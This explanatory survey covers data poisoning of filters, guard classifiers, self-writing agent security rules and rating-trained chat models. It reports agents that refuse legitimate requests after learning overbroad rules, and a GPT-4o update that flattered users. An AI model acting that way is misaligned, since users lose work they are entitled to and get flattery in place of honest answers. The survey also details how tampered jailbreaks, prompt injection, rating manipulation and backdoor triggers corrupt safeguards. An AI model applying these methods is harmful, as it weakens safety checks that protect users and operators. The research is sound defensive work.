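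Suppose a mail service knows that prize draws are spam and personal letters are ham. It also knows that one of pharmacy mail and casino mail is spam and the other is ham, but the filter has to learn which is which. Whichever is spam makes up 10 percent of all spam, and the other makes up 10 percent of all ham.

If pharmacy mail is spam and casino mail is ham, 1,000 honest examples of spam contain 900 prize draws and 100 pharmacy messages, and the attacker adds 100 casino messages labeled spam. If it is the other way round, the honest examples contain 100 casino messages instead, and the attacker adds 100 pharmacy messages. Either way, the filter receives 900 prize draws, 100 pharmacy messages and 100 casino messages, all labeled spam. The attacker also adds 100 messages of whichever kind is really spam to the ham examples, labeled ham.

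No filter can tell the two situations apart, whatever its learning algorithm and however many examples it has. If it picks the wrong one, it misclassifies 10 percent of the spam and 10 percent of the ham. The attacker supplied 100 of every 1,100 examples, which is ε/(1 + ε) for ε = 0.1, or about 9.1 percent.

An attacker who controls a share ν of the examples can therefore force an error rate of ν/(1 − ν) in the worst case. The final shift of the running center, measured in radii, is also ν/(1 − ν), which is the number of attack examples for each honest one. In both cases the attacker uses those examples to cancel out honest evidence. Kloft and Laskov's limit is the most an attacker can achieve against one simple detector, while Kearns and Li's is damage that no learner can rule out in the worst case.

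A real mail service's filter could do better than this limit if it has other evidence about pharmacy and casino mail. But the limit isn't wildly pessimistic, because Kearns and Li showed that, for the types of rules they studied, a learner with enough data and computing time can meet its target if the attacker's share is below ε/4.

Learners trained on only one kind of example can tolerate much less. Many anomaly detectors are in this group because they train only on data assumed to be normal. Kearns and Li considered rules that require several conditions, chosen from n yes-or-no features, to hold at once. A learner trained only on examples that satisfy the rule can tolerate an attacker who controls less than ε/(n − 1) of the data, where ε is the target error. With 101 features and a target error of 10 percent, the limit is 0.1 percent.

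Random labeling errors, as in the earlier spam example, are much easier to overcome than errors an adversary chooses. For adversarial errors, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that the lowest error rate any method can guarantee is still essentially the adversary's share of the examples.

Correct labels don't fully solve the problem either. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) proves that examples added by an adversary can make learning harder even when their labels agree with the true rule. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is a practical example.

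### An attacker who watches the learner

Kearns and Li's limit applies when the correct rule stays the same. More recent theory covers learners that update continuously while an attacker watches and responds. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the running-center rule as one example. In its model, each new data point has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, who chooses it after seeing everything the learner has done so far.

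They calculate a certificate, which is an upper bound on the average damage that any such attacker can cause in the long run. An operator can then choose the learner's settings to minimize

b + κC,

where b is the average error without an attacker, C is the certificate and κ is the weight the operator gives to security. A larger κ leads to settings that are safer under attack but may perform worse on honest data.

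Bose and colleagues require the attacker's points to stay within a fixed distance of the true center, whereas Kloft and Laskov measure that distance from the detector's current center. If the maximum distance is 1, measuring from the true center lowers the final shift from ν/(1 − ν) to ν, where ν is the attacker's share of the data. An attacker with 20 percent of the data then moves the center by 0.2 instead of 0.25, and one with 90 percent moves it by 0.9 instead of 9.

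An operator could get this protection by comparing new data with a trusted old sample. But if normal behavior drifts far enough from that sample, the check will start to reject legitimate data too.

Bose and colleagues also consider regularization as a defense, which pulls the learner's parameters toward a fixed value. In the running-center model, a pull of strength σ toward the starting point lowers the final shift to νr/(1 − ν + σ). With σ = 0.2, a 20 percent attacker moves the center by 0.2 instead of 0.25. But even without an attacker, the center falls short by a sixth of all the drift since the start, in addition to its ordinary lag, and this gap grows as the drift continues.

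Bose and colleagues tested attacks on image data with between 1 and 5 percent of the data poisoned, and every attack did less damage than the certificates allowed. Poorly chosen settings left the learner much more vulnerable. But in their theory they assume that honest data always follow the same distribution, so a certificate doesn't measure how well a learner keeps up with drift. They calculated certificates only for running averages and linear classifiers, and left deep learning to future work.

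Methods for prediction with expert advice require no assumption about the attacker's share, but they guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best predictor in a given set.

### Where the model fails for neural networks

A running center has only one position, so old data always limits how far new data can move it. A large neural classifier can learn something new about one kind of input while changing little else. For example, Sangfor's guard classifier learned about gambling in a single round. The examples kept from earlier rounds contained little about gambling, so they did little to limit the change. They would have done equally little if someone had poisoned the new gambling examples.

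Even in simple filters, the attacker's share of the examples that affect a particular verdict therefore matters more than their share of the whole training set. The dictionary attack made up 1 percent of messages, which would move a running center by at most about 0.01 radii. It did far more damage to SpamBayes because the attacker had supplied most of the messages that contained any given rare word.

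In some experiments on language models, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data, although the attack in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* depended on the share. A comment on that post suggests that the results differ because clean examples counteract a broad change in a model's behavior but have little effect on its response to a rare trigger phrase that never occurs in them.

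More poison can also make an attack on a neural network less effective, which never happens in the running-center model. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), Yang, Lie and Papernot attacked a malware classifier paired with CADE, a program that picks out unfamiliar files for human inspection. Much like the running-center detector, CADE measures how far a file lies from the center of each class. But a neural network determines each file's position, and retraining the network changes those positions.

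The attacker added a trigger, a particular set of changes to a file's features, to harmless files that the defender would use for training. The aim was for malware with the same trigger to fool the classifier and stay out of the 500 files that CADE ranked as most unfamiliar. Beyond a certain point, adding more of these poisoned files lowered the attack's success rate. CADE's network has to keep enough information about each file to reconstruct it, and there wasn't enough room near the center of the harmless class for so many different ones. The network therefore moved files with the trigger farther away, where CADE was more likely to flag them.

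Poisoning may also be harder to detect in a neural network than in the running-center model, where an operator can plot the center every day and see if it moves, even if the cause isn't clear. Some defenses look for poison by measuring how sharply a network's loss curves as its inputs change. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) proves, in a mathematical model of very wide neural networks, that poison can remain effective while its influence on this curvature shrinks to almost nothing, so these defenses cannot detect it.

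## Safety classifiers for language models that learn from attacks

A company that runs a chatbot may learn about a new jailbreak from one or two examples, after its guard classifier has let them through. If it waited for thousands more before retraining, attackers could use the jailbreak in the meantime. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each example, such as having a language model write many similar examples or a general rule. Both methods let a single example change the defense more, even if an attacker supplied it.

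### From one jailbreak to a thousand

Fixed defenses had a poor record, and people had publicly broken some of them within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed that developers accept that some jailbreaks will get through, watch for them, and quickly retrain the guard to block the whole class of similar attacks.

The method assumes that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterward, for example with a check that is too slow to run during the conversation. A language model then reads the jailbreak, summarizes how it works, and writes new prompts that use the same trick to make other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues had the model try to write 1,000 variants for each kind of jailbreak, then trained the guard on these variants and on harmless prompts from real ChatGPT conversations.

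Tests of the method covered six kinds of jailbreak and three language models of the time, including GPT-4o. After the guard had learned from one example of each kind, the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same kinds fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions, such as requests in Morse code when the guard had only seen other codes, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly.

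Much of the gain came from the variety of the examples. When Peng and colleagues filled a training set of the same size with exact copies of the observed jailbreaks, about 12 percent of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3 percent when they used the variants. A guard can learn to block copies of a prompt by memorizing its wording, but variants on many different subjects share only the jailbreak technique.

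Rapid Response always lets the first few attacks through. Peng and colleagues therefore thought it would work best against harms that require many exchanges with a jailbroken model, and might be inadequate where a single answer could do serious damage. They also warned that attackers who knew about the method might find ways to exploit it.

### Rapid Response at Anthropic

Anthropic adopted the method for the classifiers that block its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier version. The company trained a classifier on variants of the older half of the prompts and tested it on the newer half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and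 evaluating it another hour or two, but putting it into use could take days.

The retrained classifier also blocked harmless material more often. On a set of advanced biology questions, its false positive rate rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic thought this was probably because it had learned to block more biology in general. Few users ask such questions, but a classifier that blocked harmless everyday requests at close to that rate would be unusable. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an earlier system refused only 0.38 percent of real traffic, but that rate and the computing power it needed were together enough to limit its use.

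Anthropic still retrains its classifiers in response to individual reports. In June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of a new model, Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The company's tests had found that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic didn't name the training method, so its 2025 report is the clearer evidence that it uses Rapid Response.

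An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers for new threats. The company can reduce them later, but this takes work. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. It then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent. A company that discovered its classifier had been poisoned might need to do similar work to repair it.

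Outsiders can supply some of the examples that a classifier learns from. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for jailbreaks that worked across a whole field of dangerous questions, and it paid other companies to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. In 2026, it invited security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. These programs help Anthropic find weaknesses before criminals do, but they also let strangers send it examples.

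### How multiplication changes an attacker's share

Suppose a developer retrains a guard on n reported jailbreaks and h harmless prompts, and an attacker has tampered with m of the jailbreaks. If a language model turns each jailbreak into k variants, the poisoning rate is

km / (kn + h).

A developer might train a classifier on 3,000 harmless prompts and ten reported jailbreaks, one of which an attacker has tampered with. If the developer uses each jailbreak once, the attacker supplies 1 of 3,010 examples, or about 0.03 percent. If the developer turns each jailbreak into 300 variants, the attacker has shaped 300 of 6,000 examples, or 5 percent. More variants would raise the poisoning rate toward m/n, the fraction of reported jailbreaks that were tampered with, which is 10 percent here.

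The developer also multiplies the jailbreaks that didn't come from the attacker, so the attacker's share of the harmful examples stays at 10 percent. The poisoning rate rises because the harmful examples carry more weight relative to the harmless ones. Training on 300 exact copies of each jailbreak would give the attacker the same share. For a guard to learn a new threat from a handful of examples, the developer must give each one a lot of weight, whatever the method.

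The attacker's share is largest when a threat is new and few people have reported it. If the attacker submits the first example of a new kind of jailbreak, all the variants come from that example. Sangfor's system, which also generates many examples from a few, has the same weakness.

### Eighteen tampered jailbreaks

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned a guard in their own version of the Rapid Response system. They say the method is part of working products, including Anthropic's, and the first author is affiliated with Anthropic. In their experiments, the attacker could submit jailbreaks but could not change labels or harmless examples. Each submission had to be a working jailbreak, so the defender was right to label it harmful.

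Half of the 6,000 training examples were harmless prompts from real users, and half were variants of 900 jailbreaks. Each jailbreak produced about three variants, so 18 tampered jailbreaks were enough to poison about 1 percent of the training set. If each jailbreak had been used only once, those 18 would have made up about 0.5 percent. In the original Rapid Response experiment, where one jailbreak could produce 1,000 variants, a single tampered jailbreak would probably have been enough to reach 1 percent.

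Huang and colleagues first tried to make the guard block harmless prompts. Without poisoning, it blocked almost none of them. Each row of the table shows a separate attack at a poisoning rate of 1 percent.

| Harmless prompts the attacker targeted | Share blocked after poisoning |
|---|---|
| Professional law questions | 98% |
| Econometrics questions | 96% |
| International law questions | 75% |
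| Machine learning questions | 73% |
| High school biology questions | 47% |
| Multiple-choice questions on any subject | 100% |
| Questions in JSON, a common data format | 100% |

The attacks mostly affected the prompts they targeted. After attacks on single subjects, the guard blocked an average of 4.7 percent of questions on other subjects. The attack on econometrics caused it to block more than that, especially in related fields such as machine learning. An attack on prompts that mentioned ChatGPT made the guard block at least 95 percent of them, but fewer than 20 percent of those that mentioned its competitor Claude. A company could use such an attack to block questions about a rival's product.

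One attack made the guard block every prompt in a set of programming tasks but none in a sample of ordinary conversations. An operator who tested the guard only on ordinary conversations would not have noticed the attack. The focused attack on SpamBayes was hard to notice for the same reason.

An attacker who poisoned 1 percent of the training set could also make the guard miss up to 96 percent of the harmful prompts the attacker had prepared to exploit the poisoning.

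Huang and colleagues tried two defenses. In the first, a language model inspected each submitted jailbreak before the system generated more examples from it. The model missed about 10 percent of the tampered jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the untampered ones. Screening is difficult because even an untampered jailbreak looks like an attempt to manipulate a language model.

The second defense worked much better. It replaced the model that writes the variants with one that Meta had trained to resist manipulation, and the false positive rate on professional law questions fell from 98 percent to 0. But the researchers tested it only against handwritten attacks that they did not adapt to the new model. Other researchers have broken the same model's resistance with adaptive attacks, and Huang and colleagues expect that such attacks could succeed here too.

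### A defense that writes its own rules

A system can also learn from an attack without retraining a model. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) presents SED, a system that writes security rules for AI agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as reading messages and editing files. It may encounter prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads while working for someone else.

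After each task, a language model judge checks the full record of the agent's actions for harmful behavior. If it flags any, SED writes one or more rules that describe when they apply, what signs to look for and how to respond. SED groups related rules under more general ones. Before the next task, it adds the three most relevant rules, along with the general rules above them, to the agent's instructions.

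On AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, SED reduced the attackers' success rate from 49 percent to 0.42 percent. The best of four other defenses reduced it to 3.7 percent. The agent completed as many ordinary tasks with SED as without it.

SED works partly because it generalizes from the attacks it has seen. Le and colleagues tested it against an attack that keeps rewriting its prompts based on the agent's answers. The attack succeeded 50 percent of the time without a defense, and 20 percent when the agent could look up earlier attacks. The rate fell to 14 percent when SED turned those attacks into rules, and to 8 percent when it also grouped the rules under broader ones. Broad rules can stop new attacks, but they can also block legitimate requests.

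In another test by Le and colleagues, SED wrote 14 rules after 11 harmful episodes, and the agent then refused 5.1 percent of harmless tasks, compared with none before.

### One real attack and a rule that is too broad

In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) showed that an attacker can make this drawback much worse. Their agent worked in a simulated version of Slack, a workplace messaging service. The attacker used prompt injection to make the agent add an outsider to a private channel. SED's judge correctly labeled the episode harmful, and SED wrote a rule to prevent a repeat.

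SED could learn to distrust adding or inviting people in general, when it should have learned only to ignore such instructions when they come from a message or web page. The agent then refused its own user's legitimate requests to add or invite people.

Noor and Jiang ran five such tasks ten times each. With a version of SED that had learned from a different attack, the agent completed all 50. After SED had also learned from the attacker's episode, the agent completed 18, and it refused at least one legitimate request in every run. The success rate was 52 percent in a second batch of ten runs, compared with 36 percent in the first, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

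The defense still worked against the original attack, which failed in all 60 attempts. The agent also completed every unrelated task. The damage was probably this narrow because SED retrieves only rules that seem relevant to the current task.

One poisoned episode was enough, and further ones did not broaden the rule. As the agent handled harmless tasks afterward, its success rate recovered to about 60 to 65 percent, but SED never deleted the rule, and the agent still had trouble adding several people at once.

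Like the attack on SED, the dictionary attack on SpamBayes worked through correct labels, so better labels would not have prevented either one. SpamBayes learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, and SED learned to treat an ordinary action as a sign of harm, because attackers had deliberately included them in harmful content.

SpamBayes was harder to mislead in one respect. It also learned from legitimate mail, so words common in that mail still counted as signs of a legitimate message after the attack. SED stores nothing from harmless episodes, so even if users had safely added colleagues to channels hundreds of times, it would have no record of this when it wrote the rule.

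The attack works only if the agent first follows the injected instructions. Noor and Jiang found that three other models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted the injections they tried, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from and wrote no bad rule. On the remaining model they tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the attack worked, but the results varied more because SED sometimes wrote a suitably narrow rule.

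The resistant models may still be vulnerable to a different injection. In Le and colleagues' experiments, an undefended Kimi K3 carried out 26 to 41 percent of the hidden instructions in three simulated workplaces. An attacker who found an instruction that worked could perhaps poison SED's rules on the resistant models too, although nobody has tested this.

Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways to corrupt SED, and all of them failed:

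- They tried to get their own instructions copied into a rule, but SED wrote a defensive rule instead.
- They added other memories to crowd out a useful rule, but SED still ranked the useful rule highly because it was relevant.
- They tried to steer SED into merging related rules into an unsafe one, but it kept or strengthened the protection.
- They planted false reports of harm in the data the agent read, and the judge rejected all ten because it looked at what the agent had actually done.
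- They divided a harmful act into steps that each looked innocent, and the judge recognized the harm in all three cases.

These are small tests of one system, and a more persistent attacker might do better. But they suggest the judge was hard to fool about attacks that really happened, and the attack that succeeded didn't need to fool it.

### When harmless episodes become rules

The judge made more mistakes about harmless behavior. Noor and Jiang found that it sometimes labeled legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague to a channel or summarizing a restricted channel for someone allowed to read it. SED can then write a rule against the action, even though no attacker was involved. This is self-poisoning, as in the malware detectors that learned from their own wrong verdicts. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

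In tests by Le and colleagues, some harmless tasks included steps that looked harmful on their own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge labeled these episodes harmful, and SED's new rules then blocked similar tasks. This lowered the agent's score slightly, from 64.7 percent when SED was stopped from learning during the harmless tasks to 63.1 percent when it continued learning.

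The loss was small in this test, but SED can't easily correct a mistaken rule by itself. Once the agent starts refusing a kind of task, it no longer produces evidence that such tasks are safe, and SED wouldn't store that evidence anyway. The good results on AgentDojo also give little information about this problem. According to Noor and Jiang, the released code for that test uses the benchmark's own answers to decide which episodes SED should learn from, whereas an operator would have to rely on the judge.

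### Rules that come with exceptions

Some newer designs make it harder for a system to learn overly broad rules. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests each new rule on harmless data before using it. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds exceptions into the rules themselves. It learns from pairs of similar-looking prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and uses each pair to write a rule that covers both when to block a request and when to allow one. For instance, a rule that blocks fictional stories asking for instructions for making weapons would also allow a request for ideas about safety procedures.

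On a test of harmful and harmless tasks for agents, Membrane refused 7 to 14 percent of the harmless ones, while earlier guards refused 28 to 85 percent. But the method needs a suitable harmless prompt for every attack, and Choi and colleagues had to write these themselves for one of their two benchmarks.

They also tested what happens when an attacker poisons the system's memory. As with SED, the poison mainly caused false positives. Noor and Jiang quote the results for a poisoning rate of 20 percent, where the share of harmless prompts that the system refused rose from 10.8 to 15.4 percent, while the success rate of attacks rose only from 2.1 to 2.5 percent.

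Membrane's increase of 4.6 percentage points looks small next to SED's fall from 50 completed tasks to 18 after a single poisoned episode, partly because the two were measured differently. Choi and colleagues averaged over harmless prompts on many subjects, while Noor and Jiang counted only tasks that resembled the attack. If their five tasks had been part of a set of 100 and the other 95 had been unaffected, the same damage would have lowered the average success rate by only 3.2 points. An average like Membrane's could therefore hide a nearly complete block on one small subject.

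## Chat models trained on users' ratings

SED adds rules to an agent's instructions and leaves the language model unchanged, but user feedback can also be used to retrain the model. Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some companies use the clicks as training data. Like a filter, a chat model learns what to refuse, and it goes through much the same retraining loop, with ratings in place of labels. An attacker who can influence this loop could change what the model tells people.

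### How a rating changes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on good answers written by people or other models. The model then writes its own answers to a set of prompts. Each answer gets a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward can combine several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

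People can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so companies often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. A common kind assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If A's reward is one point higher, this probability is 73 percent. Training adjusts the rewards until the probabilities fit the choices people actually made.

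Some methods do without a reward model. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single ratings, and makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers in which a person chose A over B. It increases the margin

log[π(A) / π₀(A)] − log[π(B) / π₀(B)],

where π₀ is the probability of an answer before this training and π is its probability now.

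### Teaching a model a false claim

Earlier researchers who poisoned preference training mostly assumed that the attacker could write the model's answers as well as the prompts. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with only an ordinary user's access, who chooses the prompts and ratings while the model writes every answer. The attacker can't upvote a false statement that the model never makes, so they have to find prompts that make the model produce it some of the time, and upvote it when it appears.

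One experiment used an invented animal called a wag. The researchers used KTO to train a model on 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preference data. They then asked the model to choose between a statement that the animal exists and one that it doesn't. It chose the false statement 5 percent of the time before the attack and 51 percent afterward, or 65 percent when the attacker's prompts also contained a question about the animal. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so such a test would not have revealed the attack.

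With the same amount of poison, the model chose a false financial headline 81 percent of the time, up from 34 percent. In a third experiment, the attacker upvoted code with a security flaw. The model then chose the flawed code over a secure version 53 percent of the time and included the flaw in 60 percent of the programs it wrote.

A model that guessed at random would choose the false statement half the time, so the rise from 5 to 51 percent in the multiple-choice results could mean that the model had become unsure of the right answer without learning the wrong one. The 81 percent for fake news is better evidence that the model learned a false claim.

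When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions such as "What is a wag?", the attack mostly failed. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40 percent of them poisoned, the model still gave its original answers about both the invented animal and the news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it repeated the false claim in 16 percent of its answers. When the attacker had direct access to the training data, 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000 were enough to make the model repeat the false claim in 93 percent of its answers. Preference training can therefore teach a model a new fact, but an attacker who can only prompt and vote is much less able to do so. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attack on code worked better because the model could already write both versions, and training only had to make one more common.

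The two models in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chat models are thought to have. The researchers also tried their prompts on GPT-5, then a leading model, and it produced the false statement 43 percent of the time. This shows that an attacker could get a large model to write a false statement to upvote, but not that the upvotes would change the model.

The attack was also much weaker with DPO, where it reached 11 percent on multiple-choice questions and 5 percent on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable to their KTO results, although KTO had reached 65 percent on the multiple-choice questions. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found a limited effect, even with an attacker who could add whole preference pairs to the training data. The attacker tried to make a model express negative opinions about AI whenever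 the subject came up. With 10 percent of the pairs poisoned, this worked 30 percent of the time on one model and 7 percent on another.

This may be because DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers' log probabilities. Suppose the attacker's answer and the honest one both start with a probability of 1 percent. If training lowers the honest answer to 0.1 percent, the difference grows by 2.3, but the attacker's answer is no more likely than before.

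### The number of poisoned examples and their share

A chatbot with millions of users collects far more ratings than any of these experiments used, but that volume may not protect it from a few hundred false ones. In a fake-news test, Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones. The model still chose the false headline 73 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without poisoning. Across their multiple-choice tests, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do little to push it back. Ordinary mail similarly did little to protect rare words from the dictionary attack on SpamBayes.

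The largest test of this idea poisoned the text that language models first learn from. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

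Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model trains on example answers. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests but comply if a trigger phrase followed. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when the clean data had 100,000 examples as when it had 1,000.

However, these attackers wrote whole training examples, including the answers, and the experiments did not include preference training. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage would survive the later ones. In one of their tests, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

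Clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small model on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for a kind of bird and got a name out of use since the nineteenth century. When they asked the model about other subjects and mentioned Michael, it answered like someone from the nineteenth century 8 percent of the time. They repeated the training with 20,000 added examples in which users with other names got modern bird names. The figure rose to 72 percent when they mentioned Michael, but stayed low for users with other names.

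Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, and a small version shows the idea. Suppose the old-fashioned style can depend on the task of naming birds, with strength a, or on the name Michael, with strength b. With p poisoned examples and c clean ones, training minimizes

p(1 − a − b)² + ca² + a² + 20b².

The first term penalizes not producing the old style in the poisoned examples, and the second penalizes producing it in the clean ones. The last two terms penalize large strengths, and the larger weight on b makes the name harder to learn than the task. With 100 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the best values are about 0.94 for a and 0.05 for b, so the style depends almost entirely on the task. Adding 1,000 clean examples, which involve the same task without the style, prevents the model from relying on the task alone and raises b to 0.82.

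With a very large amount of clean data, b approaches p/(p + 20), which depends on the number of poisoned examples but not on their share. This limit is 0.83 for 100 poisoned examples and 0.2 for five, so the attacker still needs a minimum number. Clarke and colleagues also found a minimum. In a second model, 600 poisoned examples among the clean ones produced the old style 77 percent of the time, but 100 produced it only 8 percent.

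An operator who tested a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore conclude that it was harmless. But Clarke and colleagues used written answers instead of ratings, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones and weaker when unrelated examples were used. Most ratings of a popular chatbot would be unrelated to an attacker's subject, so it isn't clear that they would strengthen an attack.

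The attacker's share of the training data still matters for broader damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The decline was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training.

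Theoretical results on preference training are less alarming than the experiments with triggers. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds preference pairs to a fixed collection may need many of them to mislead the training. It also cites an attack that reverses only a small, carefully chosen set of existing preferences, but an ordinary user can't edit other people's ratings.

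A company can avoid the problem when a program can check the model's answers, as with many mathematics questions. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on such checks uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt. This doesn't help with questions a program can't check, such as whether advice to a grieving person is kind.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot, but it is weak evidence about retraining. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and other abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which it did not describe. Users produced some of the worst messages by telling Tay to repeat what they wrote, which required no learning. NIST lists Tay as a case of poisoning, but Microsoft's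 public explanation did not establish that retraining on users' messages caused the others.

### Honest ratings that favor flattery

Ratings can make a model worse even when nobody is attacking it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

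The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

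OpenAI presented this as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI did not publish a test that separated the effects of these changes, so ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but it isn't known how much.

OpenAI's checks before the release had missed the problem. None of the tests it required for a release measured sycophancy, and the results of its other automated tests looked good. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. Such user trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win ratings by flattery could do well in them the same way.

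Limiting each user's influence can help against a few attackers, but not when most users honestly prefer flattery. The mistake is to use their ratings, which accurately reflect what they like, as a measure of which answers are good.

Meta had a similar experience with the AI characters that users talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how the company developed 15 versions of the underlying model to increase how much people used them. It trained small models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a decision to continue the conversation. These two predictions agreed well with Meta's main reward model, which learned from the choices of trained annotators. Even so, Nie and colleagues concluded that predicted reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward, for four reasons:

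- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the predictor favored long answers over questions.
- Many gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or saying goodnight, so the predictor learned to reward flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings depended on the kind of conversation, so the predictor could guess a rating without judging the answer.
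- The predictor gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

For example, suppose users approve of 90 percent of answers in romantic role-play and 50 percent of answers to requests for images. If the two kinds of conversation are equally common, a predictor that recognizes only which kind it is seeing would be right 70 percent of the time without having learned anything about which answers are better.

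Meta's twelfth version shows the risk of training too hard on an imperfect reward. The reward model rated its answers better than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time on conversations from users, but only 43.7 percent on conversations from internal testing. After release, use per active user fell by 2.9 percent. The main reward came from trained annotators, so replacing users' ratings with more careful ones does not remove the risk. Afterward, Nie and colleagues used the predicted reactions only to help choose the best of several answers as training examples.

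Users may also reward a model for failing to refuse. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied users' replies to models' answers in two public collections of conversations. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and the researchers noticed that users tended to praise a model for answering improper requests. In one collection, many of the prompts that led to praise were jailbreaks, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue.

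These users may never have thought about retraining, but a company that trained its model to repeat the answers they praised could teach it to refuse fewer requests. The difference in toxicity was small, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how much harm such training would do.

### What users notice and other models miss

A company could try to avoid these problems by ignoring users and having another language model judge the answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that this would lose useful information. They planted errors, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code, in answers to 500 difficult questions. They then asked two models to improve each answer, once with feedback that explained how to fix the error and once without it. They also ran the test on 1,000 cases from real conversations, using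 the feedback users had written.

| | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Smaller model, planted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Larger model, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

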